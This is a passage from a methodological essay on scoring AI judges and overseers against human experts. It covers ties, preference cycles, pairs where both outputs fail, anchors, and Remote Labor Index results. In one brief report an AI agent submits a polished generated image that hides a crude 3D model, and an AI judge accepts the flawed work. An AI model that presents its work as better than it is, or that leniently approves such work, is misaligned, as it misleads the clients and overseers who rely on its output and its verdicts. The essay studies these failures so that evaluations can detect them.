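If researchers also drop cases where the *overseer* ties, it can raise its score by tying on hard cases. Some correlation statistics are undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so the workshop's averages left those sentences out. One metric with many ties scored 0.281 to a rival's 0.270, but its average covered only 773 sentences, compared with the rival's 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, the rival scored 0.296.

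Asking experts the reason for each tie would settle part of the dispute. When an expert says she can't judge a pair, researchers can discard it without losing evidence about the overseer. When she says the outputs are equally good, an overseer that strongly prefers one should lose credit. Researchers could separately report ties between outputs with offsetting strengths, since an overseer may have a good reason to prefer either output.

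## What if expert preferences go in circles?

An overseer that gives each output a single score can't fully agree with experts who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because any ranking of the three outputs contradicts at least one of those preferences. Repeating the judgments removes such a *preference cycle* if it came from random error, but not if it came from a conflict between experts or between the qualities they value. Researchers have measured cycles in AI judges and looked for them in votes by the general public, but they have published very little on how often experts' judgments of AI outputs form cycles.

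### Three causes of cycles

Random error is the simplest cause of circular preferences. Suppose an expert chooses at the rates in the earlier Bradley–Terry example: 75% for A over B, 75% for B over C and 90% for A over C. If her errors are independent, her three choices form a cycle 11% of the time. If she can't tell the outputs apart and guesses, her choices form a cycle 25% of the time.

An expert can also produce a cycle without making any errors, by judging different pairs on different qualities. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, credit this explanation to Amos Tversky (1969), among others. Suppose a lawyer compares three memos with the following qualities.

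| Memo | Accuracy | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 3 |

The expert chooses the more accurate of two memos if their accuracy scores differ by at least two points, and otherwise the clearer one. She therefore prefers memo A to B and B to C for their clarity, but C to A for its accuracy. She would make the same choices tomorrow, so asking her again wouldn't break the cycle.

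The third cause requires several experts, each of whom may be consistent. Condorcet described it in 1785 as a paradox of voting. Expert 1 ranks the outputs A-B-C, expert 2 ranks them B-C-A, and expert 3 ranks them C-A-B. Experts 1 and 3 prefer A to B, experts 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and experts 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, with a two-to-one vote on every pair. A panel of 300 experts split equally among the same three rankings would produce the same cycle.

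Majority cycles should be uncommon in small panels. If three experts each ranked three options at random, they would produce a cycle one time in 18.

### How the three experts would score an overseer

The table shows how an overseer would score against this panel, depending on how it ranks the outputs. The three experts made nine individual choices in total.

| Overseer's ranking | Majority preferences matched | Individual choices matched |
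| --- | --- | --- |
| A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B | 2 of 3 | 5 of 9 |
| C-B-A, A-C-B or B-A-C | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |

The best possible pair accuracy against the majority is 67%, which is also what each of the three experts would score. Taking the majority also exaggerates the difference between overseers. The two groups of rankings differ in accuracy by 33 percentage points when scored against the majority, but by only 11 points when scored against the individual choices.

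The Bradley–Terry model gives all three outputs the same score, because each wins three of its six individual comparisons. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although the experts split two to one. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives the general condition for an exact fit: the log odds of the preferences must add up to zero around every cycle. Here, each preference has log odds of ln 2, so the three add up to about 2.08. A researcher who saw only the equal scores might conclude that the experts found the outputs equally good, although none of them did.

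Any two of these experts agree on only one pair in three. If the experts made only independent random errors, and each was right at least half the time, any two would agree on at least half the pairs in the long run. The earlier method of estimating a ceiling from the experts' agreement assumes that all disagreement is error, so it would fail here.

### Telling a real cycle from noise

If the same experts judge every pair several times, researchers can tell what causes a cycle. Cycles from random error tend to disappear when researchers take each expert's majority choice for each pair. Cycles like the lawyer's recur in a single expert's choices, while cycles from conflict within the panel appear only when researchers combine the experts' choices.

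Most datasets don't have that many repeats, so statisticians test the preference rates instead. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, if the first two rates are 75% and 70%, A must beat C at least 75% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this rule, as does any model that gives each output one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score.

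The rule is stricter than a ban on cycles. In the earlier example, the experts had 75% preferences for A over B and for B over C, but split evenly between A and C. This breaks the rule by 25 percentage points without forming a cycle. The weak version of the rule requires only that A beat C at least half the time, so breaking it means the majority preferences form a cycle.

Even preferences that follow a single ranking will break the strong rule in a small sample. The usual measure of violations counts only shortfalls, not cases where A beats C more often than the rule requires, so errors don't cancel out. Chawla and colleagues therefore compare the real data with simulated data that follow a single ranking with noise. They order the items by average win rate and calculate the average shortfall over all groups of three. They then fit a rising curve that predicts how often one item beats another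 from the gap between their average win rates. From this curve they generate 1,000 artificial datasets with as many comparisons per pair as the real one. If the average shortfall is larger in the real data than in nearly all the artificial datasets, noise around a single ranking is unlikely to explain it.

The curve is approximate because it uses gaps in average win rates in place of gaps in the underlying scores, which works best when the scores are close together. A small excess over the simulated noise is therefore weak evidence, even if it is statistically significant.

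### Cycles in AI judges

Chawla and colleagues applied this test to seven open AI models with up to 35 billion parameters. The models compared every pair from sets of 50 items on four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. To rule out effects of wording and position, the researchers used four versions of each prompt, showed the items in both orders, and repeated the test for each combination of version and order.

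The violations exceeded the simulated noise for every model and task. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for one model on the cities task to 9.2 points for another on the self-driving car task. In one clear case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues think such models may hold several rankings, each consistent in itself, and switch between them, much as a panel contains several experts. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings, in which each comparison follows one ranking drawn at random. The mixture usually predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the self-driving car and half-lives.

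The mixture is at best part of the explanation. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit used only one ranking, even though the test had found excess violations there. One of these, OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, had an excess of 7.7 points, which a single ranking can't produce. In two other cases, the fit used almost all five available rankings, and in tests on artificial data, five rankings were harder to recover than three or fewer.

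Questions about city sizes and half-lives have correct answers, so circular judgments about them can't reflect a legitimate conflict of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in its main one. An AI overseer whose judgments go in circles may just be confused about a fact.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure that Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in 1940. The *coefficient of consistency* is 1 minus the number of circular triples divided by the largest possible number. Three outputs in a cycle have a coefficient of 0. If a fourth output loses to all three, one of the four triples is circular. At most two could be, so the coefficient is 0.5. In large sets, no more than about a quarter of triples can be circular.

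Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters judged which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. The households were in three sets of 325 to 698, and the patients were in one set of 500. The models compared about 40% of the possible pairs. Their coefficients ranged from about 0.79 to 0.93, so roughly 2% to 5% of triples were circular.

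Pokharel and colleagues argue that these cycles don't behave like Bradley–Terry noise, but the result they cite doesn't rule out noise. In a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores, doubling the number of items cuts the share of circular triples to about a quarter, because most triples then contain items far apart in quality. In the real data, the share stayed roughly constant as the number of items changed. However, the researchers varied that number by drawing random subsets of the same households and patients. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the full set, so the share would stay constant on average whatever caused the cycles.

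They also found that on the family households, Qwen had the lowest consistency (0.79, compared with 0.87 for LLaMA), but its rankings changed the least between two runs (a rank correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.88). An overseer with fewer cycles doesn't necessarily produce a more stable ranking, and neither measure shows whether the ranking is right. For example, an overseer that always preferred the longer output would never produce a cycle, even if the longer outputs were worse.

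### Evidence from people

No published study seems to report how often human experts' preferences between AI outputs go in circles. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) gathered 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, some of them from experts, but checked only AI judges for cycles. Many expert studies couldn't detect a cycle in one person's preferences, because that takes at least three outputs per task and a separate judgment of every pair. The experts in GDPval and in the study by Hwang and colleagues, for example, ranked several outputs at once.

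The closest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote between two chatbots' answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* found a circular component in these votes that was larger than sampling noise would explain. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) names three chatbots, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy, whose votes violate even the weak version of the rule. With so many possible triples, one violation could be due to chance. One chatbot in the same data beat every other, so cycles among lower-ranked chatbots needn't prevent people from agreeing on the best one.

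These votes come from different people asking different questions, so a cycle among chatbots could arise even if every voter were consistent. Such a cycle doesn't show that anyone's preferences among three answers to the same question would go in a circle.

Different groups of raters are hard to identify from pairwise preferences alone. Suppose half of a panel ranks three outputs A-B-C and the other half ranks them C-B-A. The panel splits evenly on every pair. It would also split evenly if half ranked them A-C-B and half B-C-A, or, on average, if everyone tossed a coin. Pooled pairwise votes therefore can't show that B is everyone's second choice in the first panel and C is in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of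 at least three responses.

Chawla and colleagues recovered hidden rankings from artificial pairwise data, but they had generated the data from the same model they fitted, so this shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold. They also applied it to public votes on the self-driving car. A ranking that favored children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of comparisons, one that favored doctors and executives for 26%, and a third for 15%. These are shares of comparisons, not people, because the model assigns a ranking to each choice. The 26% could therefore come from a minority who always hold the second view or from many people who hold it occasionally.

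Researchers can avoid much of this problem by having each expert judge all three pairs separately and recording who made each choice. If an expert's choices are consistent, they give her ranking. Otherwise, they form a cycle, which researchers would have missed if they had asked her for a ranking instead.

### One scale or several?

One response to cycles is to treat them as error and fit a single scale. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had an AI judge compare each of 20 systems with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. After an adjustment for length, the ranking correlated 96.4% with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, compared with 95.0% for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares every system with one baseline. That is a small gain for 20 systems. Adjusting for length raised the correlation far more, by at least 10 points under either method. *ELSPR*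 (2025) instead removed training data that led AI judges into cycles, and reports that this improved their agreement with humans.

These methods make sense for AI judges whose cycles come from confusion or the order of the answers. With an expert panel, such a filter could discard the cases where the experts' priorities conflict.

Fitting preferences to one scale can also contradict the majority. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked at triples of Chatbot Arena models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third. The Bradley–Terry ranking kept that order in only 77% of them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows how this can happen without a cycle when some differences are easier to notice than others. Suppose experts choose A over B 55% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 95% of the time because C's flaw is obvious next to B. The majority prefers A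 in both its pairs, but if experts compare all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks B first because B has more wins in total.

The other response is to treat a cycle as evidence that quality has several dimensions. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed cycles from ratings of AI responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. For instance, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on instruction following. The ratings on each criterion put the responses in a consistent order, and the cycle appears only because the deciding criterion changes from pair to pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built its test data in a similar way. Both papers use models that can represent cycles instead of placing all outputs on one scale. Because the researchers chose which criterion decided each pair, their datasets show that such cycles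 are possible but don't show that experts produce them.

Separate scores for accuracy and clarity would make the lawyer's memos a fair test. No overseer that gives each memo one overall score can match all three of her choices, but an overseer can order the memos correctly on each quality. Researchers can treat a divided panel the same way by scoring the overseer against each expert. An overseer that ranks the outputs A-B-C agrees with expert 1 on every pair and with experts 2 and 3 on one pair each. These results are much more informative than a score of 67% against the majority.

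However, scoring each quality separately doesn't determine which output is best overall. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters ranking AI models, and found that cycles were widespread. If an overseer has to choose one output, someone must still decide how much each quality counts.

### Ratings cannot form a cycle

Absolute ratings can't go in a circle, and neither can their averages, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's. This is useful when an overseer's job is to accept or reject single outputs. The lawyer would have to decide how good each memo is overall, and couldn't switch between accuracy and clarity depending on what she was comparing it with.

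Averaging a panel's ratings can hide the conflict. Suppose the three experts each give their first choice a 6, their second a 4 and their third a 2. All three outputs then average 4, as they would if every expert had rated every output 4. If researchers publish only the averages, readers can't tell whether the panel was divided or unanimous.

Now suppose expert 1 rates A, B and C at 7, 4 and 1, while the others use only 5, 4 and 3. The averages are 4.67 for A, 4 for B and 3.33 for C, which matches expert 1's ranking. This could be the right result if expert 1 gave C a 1 because it contains a dangerous error. Pairwise comparisons would have recorded only that expert 1 preferred the other two. But expert 1 may just tend to use extreme numbers, and then the reference ranking would reflect that habit rather than the quality of the outputs. Rescaling every expert's ratings to the same average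 and spread would remove the effect of the habit, but it would also remove any evidence that C is much worse and leave the three outputs tied again.

Researchers can avoid guessing by keeping each expert's ratings and asking for a reason when an expert gives a very low one. They can also turn each expert's ratings into preferences and count the votes, which would reveal the same two-to-one cycle as direct comparisons.

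## What is lost when both outputs are bad?

When both outputs in a pair are bad, an expert's preference shows which one is less bad but doesn't show that neither is usable. An overseer can therefore have high pair accuracy even if most of the outputs it picks are unacceptable. Experts can supply the missing information by saying that neither output is acceptable, by comparing outputs with work of known quality, or by rating some outputs. Each of these methods requires someone to make an absolute judgment.

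### What a score of 90% can hide

Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of outputs, and both outputs are unacceptable in 40 of them. An overseer picks the output that the experts prefer in 90 pairs, so its pair accuracy is 90%. At least 40 of the 100 outputs it picked are unacceptable, because those 40 pairs contained no acceptable output. If all 200 outputs had been good, the same choices would also have scored 90%.

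Where the overseer makes its mistakes also matters. Suppose each of the other 60 pairs contains one acceptable output and one unacceptable one. The table compares three overseers.

| Overseer | Correct in the 40 bad pairs | Correct in the 60 mixed pairs | Pair accuracy | Acceptable picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errs only in bad pairs | 30 | 60 | 90% | 60 |
| Errs only in mixed pairs | 40 | 50 | 90% | 50 |
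| Tosses a coin in bad pairs | 20 | 60 | 80% | 60 |

The coin-tossing overseer has the lowest pair accuracy, yet it picks ten more acceptable outputs than the overseer above it.

Collecting more pairwise comparisons doesn't show how many of the overseer's picks are unacceptable. Going from 100 pairs to 10,000 reduces the margin of error on a score of 90% from about 6 points to about 0.6, but the share of unacceptable picks could still be anything from 0% to 100%. If every output became worse by the same amount, the experts' preferences would stay the same, which is also why Bradley–Terry scores have no zero point.

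The problem is worst on hard tasks. If a share *a* of outputs is acceptable and failures are independent, both outputs are unacceptable in (1 − *a*)² of pairs. But different AI models often fail on the same tasks, so the true share is probably higher. If failures always coincided, it would be 1 − *a*.

| Acceptable outputs | Both bad, independent failures | Both bad, failures always coincide |
| --- | --- | --- |
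| 90% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 81% | 90% |

### When the order is enough

Some overseers only have to choose the best of several outputs. Suppose an AI system drafts eight versions of a contract and the overseer passes one to a lawyer, who will correct whatever she receives. The overseer should pass on the best draft even if all eight are poor, and pair accuracy measures this ability reasonably well. Comparisons between failed outputs can also be useful for training, because they show which attempt came closer to succeeding even when none has succeeded yet.

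The quality of the best draft matters when the overseer has another option, such as asking for new drafts or giving the job to a person. It also matters if nobody checks the draft afterwards.

### Letting experts answer "neither"

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for training reward models, with specialist annotators for science, programming and languages other than English. Annotators could say that either response was slightly better, better or much better, or that "Neither response is valid". Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers removed the pair if any of them chose that last option.

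Removing doubtful pairs makes sense for training data when there are plenty of others, but a test of overseers built this way would leave out the pairs in which both outputs are bad. In the example above, dropping the 40 bad pairs would raise the first overseer's score from 90% to 100% and lower the second's to 83%. The new scores correctly favour the first overseer, which made more acceptable picks, but they don't show that 40 of its picks were unacceptable.

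Removing a pair on a single "neither" vote is also strict. If each annotator independently gave that answer by mistake on 2% of sound pairs, three annotators would remove about 6% of them and five about 10%.

The 40,476 remaining pairs still carry some information about absolute quality. An annotator who did not vote against a pair must have considered at least one of its responses valid, so the preferred response probably met a minimum standard. The rejected response may not have, and even a "valid" response may not be good enough to send to a client.

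Researchers testing an overseer could instead keep the bad pairs and let the overseer answer "neither" as well. Each overseer in the table would then lose credit for all 40 bad pairs, because it always picks an output. Their scores would be 60%, 50% and 60%, the same as their shares of acceptable picks.

Letting experts answer "neither" works only if researchers count that answer separately from a tie. Otherwise, two useless outputs would look the same as two excellent ones. A "neither" answer also doesn't show which output was less bad, so it is better to ask experts which output they prefer and then whether that output is acceptable.

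### Comparing outputs with known work

An *anchor* is an output of known quality that experts compare other outputs with. Suppose experts prefer memo A to memo B 75% of the time, so A's Bradley–Terry score is 1.10 higher than B's. Researchers use a barely acceptable memo as the anchor and set its score to zero. If experts prefer the anchor to A 75% of the time, A scores −1.10 and B's inferred score is −2.20, so both are probably unacceptable. If they instead prefer A to the anchor 75% of the time, A scores 1.10 and B's inferred score is zero, which is the pass mark.

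Zero means "barely acceptable" here only because someone has judged the anchor to be barely acceptable, and each task needs its own anchor.

An anchor that is much better or worse than the other outputs gives little information per comparison. The information in a Bradley–Terry comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the anchor's chance of winning. This product is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so measuring the quality gap to the same precision takes about 25 times as many comparisons when the anchor wins 99% of the time.

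*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai et al., 2026) tested this with 22 AI models and 750 prompts. AI judges compared every pair of models on every prompt, which produced a full ranking. The researchers then used each model in turn as the only anchor, ranked all the models by their results against it, and compared each resulting ranking with the full one.

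With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling strength. The ranking it produced had a rank correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking, so about 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in the wrong order. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model, with a correlation of 0.818 and about 21 pairs in the wrong order. It was also the worst anchor for reproducing Chatbot Arena's human ranking, though no anchor did very well at that.

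The strongest model beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts did little to show which of the others was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the best anchor on this measure. To reliably detect that one model does better than another on 55% of informative prompts, researchers would need about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 or 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark has.

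This study was about ranking models, and the best anchor for ranking may be a poor one for judging acceptability. On hard tasks, a middling output is usually a failure, so an output that beats it may also be a failure. Comparing outputs with a barely acceptable anchor shows which ones pass, but if the anchor beats nearly all of them, the comparisons give little information about which failures are worse.

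### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of comparisons to deal with this. Its benchmark has 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and audio production. Each comes with the original brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

In the first set, reviewers compared an AI agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The share of projects that passed is the *automation rate*. In the second set, reviewers compared work by two AI agents, with the professional's work as a reference. They judged which agent was closer to completing the project or, if both had completed it, which had done better work.

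The researchers turned the second set into *Elo scores*, which are Bradley–Terry scores rescaled so that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. They fixed the professional's score at 1,000.

| Agent | Automation rate | Elo score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | 2.5% | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 468 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 454 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 436 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 411 |

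The Elo scores imply that reviewers would favour Manus over Gemini about 64% of the time. But the automation rates correspond to only six acceptable projects for Manus and two for Gemini, so both agents failed on at least 232 of the 240 projects. Nearly all the evidence that Manus was better therefore came from comparing two unacceptable pieces of work. The automation rates alone would be weak evidence, since the difference between six and two projects could easily be due to chance.

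Elo scores with the professional fixed at 1,000 show that every agent was far below professional standard, but they are an imprecise measure of how often agents reached it. Based on its score, Manus would be expected to match or beat the professional about 5.6% of the time, more than twice its measured rate of 2.5%.

The automation rate isn't a pure measure of acceptability either. Reviewers used a three-point scale that combined whether the work was as good as the professional's with whether a client would accept it. Work slightly worse than the professional's but still good enough for the client has no obvious place on that scale, so the rate may understate how often clients would accept the work.

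Automation rates have since risen considerably. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the increase may come from a more generous setup. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page describes a limit of $30 per project. The newer runs had a limit of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and used a second AI agent to criticise the work before submission.

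Fable 5 succeeded at nearly twice the rate of the next best model, but it still failed on 202 of the 240 projects. One project asked for a 3D model and images of an engagement ring with a new centre stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional. Fable 5 also produced the best floor plan of the three new models. According to the post, a client would have accepted neither the ring nor the floor plan, although a pairwise comparison with the older models would have recorded two wins.

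*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar contrast. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for employees.

### Rating one output in each pair

Experts can also rate one output in each pair against a pass mark. It is best to rate the one they prefer, because if it is unacceptable, the other should be too. In the 100-pair example, this would find all 40 bad pairs with 100 ratings instead of 200. In the other 60 pairs, the preferred output is acceptable, so experts need to rate the other output only if the overseer picked it. That happens in at most ten pairs, so 110 ratings are enough to count the overseer's unacceptable picks exactly.

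Rating only the rejected output would be much less useful, because if that output fails, the preferred one could still be acceptable or unacceptable. On MOOVE, clinicians rated answers as well as choosing between them, and the ratings showed failures in a model that ranked first on preference.

Some experts are more generous than others, which affects absolute ratings but not pairwise comparisons. Researchers who use ratings therefore need to define the pass mark and ask more than one expert about borderline outputs.

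An average rating also can't replace the pass mark. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models scored 65% on average against Epoch's criteria in an earlier round of tests. On its own, that average could mean that the models did about two thirds of the tasks perfectly or left every task about one third unfinished.

When most outputs fail, simple agreement about which ones pass is misleading too. An overseer that rejected everything would have agreed with the Remote Labor Index reviewers on 97.5% of Manus's projects. Agreement among the reviewers can mislead in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues report that the reviewers agreed on acceptance 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. Precision and recall are more informative, because an overseer that rejects everything has a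 recall of zero.

The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge for the benchmark, and its results show why ratings of old outputs may not be enough. The researchers set the judge's pass mark so that its acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then applied the same pass mark to two newer models.

| Model | Human reviewers accepted | AI judge accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
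| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, although the post names only six models in this test. But human reviewers had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work and at least 55% of the Opus 4.8 work that the judge accepted.

The researchers think the judge failed because it couldn't reliably operate the software needed to inspect the work. On an architecture project, for example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted it. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, but a judge would have to open the model to find out. A pass mark set on earlier AI models' work can't correct for flaws the judge doesn't see, so experts also need to rate some of each new AI model's outputs.

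## Does the choice of reference change which overseer looks best?

The choice of reference can change which overseer looks best, but nearly all the evidence comes from AI judges, and most studies changed something else along with the format. For example, experts who rated outputs were often answering a different question from experts who compared them. The clearest effect of format alone is that an overseer's leniency shows up when it is scored against absolute ratings but not against pairwise preferences.

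### Single outputs and whole systems

An AI judge can be the best at ordering single outputs without being the best at ranking the systems that produced them. In *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) had GPT-4o judge search results by several methods, including yes/no labels, grades from 0 to 3, and pairwise choices. Human assessors had already graded the same documents. When they had put one document in the query's top category and another in its bottom one, the pairwise method agreed with their order 91% of the time, compared with 79% for grades. The pairwise method also did best on harder pairs, where both documents were relevant but one had a higher grade, agreeing with the humans 71% of the time.

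Arabzadeh and Clarke then used each method's judgments to rank whole search systems, and compared the results with the ranking based on the human grades. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Averaged over three years of data, τ was about 0.90 for yes/no labels and for grades, but 0.86 for pairwise choices, which came fifth of twelve methods. Pairwise choices therefore put about 93% of pairs of systems in the same order as the human grades, compared with 95% for the other two methods. The difference is small, but anyone choosing a judge by its rank would have picked a different one.

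The format of the reference can't explain this change, because both tests used the same human grades. Yes/no labels did badly on single documents mainly because two relevant documents usually got the same label. These ties probably matter less when a system's score is an average over many queries.

Changing the experts, or the question they answer, can also change which overseer looks best. *Automatic Metric Validation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2018) describes two sets of human rankings of systems from the same contest, which led to inconsistent conclusions about the programs that score such systems. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) mentions a translation contest in which raters ranked the systems differently when judging grammar than when judging faithfulness to the meaning. A study that switches from ratings to preferences has to rule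 out changes in the experts and the question before it can attribute a different result to the format.

### What the experts were asked

Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested an AI judge against both experts' preferences and their judgments on separate criteria. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores long research reports that AI systems write in answer to computer science questions. It gives each report four scores:

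- answer recall, the share of the necessary points that the report covers
- answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to
- citation recall, the share of claims that the citations fully support

The judge's overall score is the average of the four.

In the main test, five experts ranked reports by six systems according to their own overall preferences. The 200 sets of three reports produced 600 pairs, and each set took 45 to 50 minutes. The judge's ranking of the six systems correlated with the experts' at 0.40 (Kendall's τ). For single reports, the correlation was 0.25. Using only the cases where both experts agreed raised the correlations to 0.60 and 0.36.

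For single reports, the judge matched the experts' verdicts on 51.6% of pairs. This is not far below the 55.0% agreement between two experts, so the judge's errors only partly explain the low figure.

The figure for whole systems is uncertain because six systems form only 15 pairs. In the final rankings for the full dataset, the judge and the experts disagree on four of those pairs, which gives a slightly higher correlation of 0.47. Two random rankings of six systems would agree at least that well about 14% of the time. Three of the four disagreements involve Elicit, a research assistant that the judge ranked second and the experts fifth. The correlation rises to 0.70 without Elicit, but the researchers excluded Elicit after seeing the disagreement. They suspect that their reformatting made its reports less appealing.

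Two smaller tests also asked for judgments on each criterion. Experts flagged irrelevant passages, rated on a 5-point scale how fully each report covered the answer, and checked the citations for five to eight claims. They then ranked the reports by overall preference. Four "near-experts" judged questions close to their field, giving 60 pairs. Five "deep experts" judged questions they had written about their own specialisms, giving 75 pairs.

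The table shows how often the order implied by each of the judge's scores matched the experts' overall preferences and their direct judgments of the same criterion.

| Judge's score | Near-experts, preference | Near-experts, same criterion | Deep experts, preference | Deep experts, same criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
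| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

If we treat each score as a separate overseer, the reference changes which one looks best. Citation precision ties for first place among the four criteria when measured against the deep experts' preferences, but it comes last when measured against their direct judgments, where answer recall comes first.

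This doesn't show that ratings are a better reference than comparisons. An expert's overall preference also depends on clarity, organisation and everything else she cares about, so even a perfect measure of recall would often disagree with it. Hwang and colleagues converted the ratings of recall into pairwise verdicts before scoring the judge, so the two references had the same format but were based on different questions. If the experts had also chosen which of two reports covered the answer more fully, the study could have separated the effect of the question from that of the format.

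The jump from 25.0% to 58.3% probably also overstates the difference. The figures represent 15 and 35 matching pairs out of 60, each with a margin of error of at least 11 points. A judge that guessed at random but declared ties as often as the experts would match at least 33% of their verdicts on average, so 25.0% looks low by chance. In the main test, which had ten times as many pairs, answer recall matched the experts' preferences 47.3% of the time.

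Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preferences only to compare systems. This is reasonable because averaging over many reports and several experts reduces the effect of any one person's priorities. Experts do weigh the criteria differently. One expert's preferences followed her own judgments of relevance and recall most closely, while another put much more weight on citation recall. But with five experts, one person's priorities still affect the average a lot, and six systems are too few to show how well the averaging works. To check how well a judge measures a single criterion, Hwang and colleagues advise asking experts the same question that the judge answers, which is sound almost by definition.

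The choice of systems affected the judge's agreement with the experts more than any change of reference in the table. The judge matched the experts on 43.4% of pairs when the comparison included only the two best systems, which were close in quality, and on 83.7% when it included one strong system and one weak one.

Hwang and colleagues also tried other AI models as the judge. GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the experts' ranking of systems (0.53) but the lowest agreement with the experts on pairs of reports (51.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the highest agreement on pairs (57.1%). But GPT-5 judged only half of the questions, and the differences are small.

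The judge agreed with near-experts more often than with deep experts, which Hwang and colleagues take as a sign that it resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. However, the 8-point gap is within the margin of error, and the two tests used different questions. In a follow-up, both groups reviewed their disagreements with the judge about relevance. The near-experts more often accepted the judge's answer, while the deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

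If a disagreement really is subjective, making the expert pick one verdict hides that, whether the verdict is a rating or a preference. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes letting raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable. They might accept both "yes" and "no" for a single output, or both "win" and "tie" for a pair. Researchers could then penalise an overseer only for verdicts the expert did not mark.

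### Leniency that preferences hide

A further test by Hwang and colleagues found an error that rankings of reports could not have revealed. Fifteen researchers checked whether the cited sources fully supported 80 claims, and they agreed with the AI judge 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, or about a quarter of all cases, the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected.

A pairwise reference can't detect this kind of leniency when it is uniform. Adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the order of the outputs, so it doesn't change pair accuracy. Overseer X in the opening example likewise ordered every pair correctly while approving bad work.

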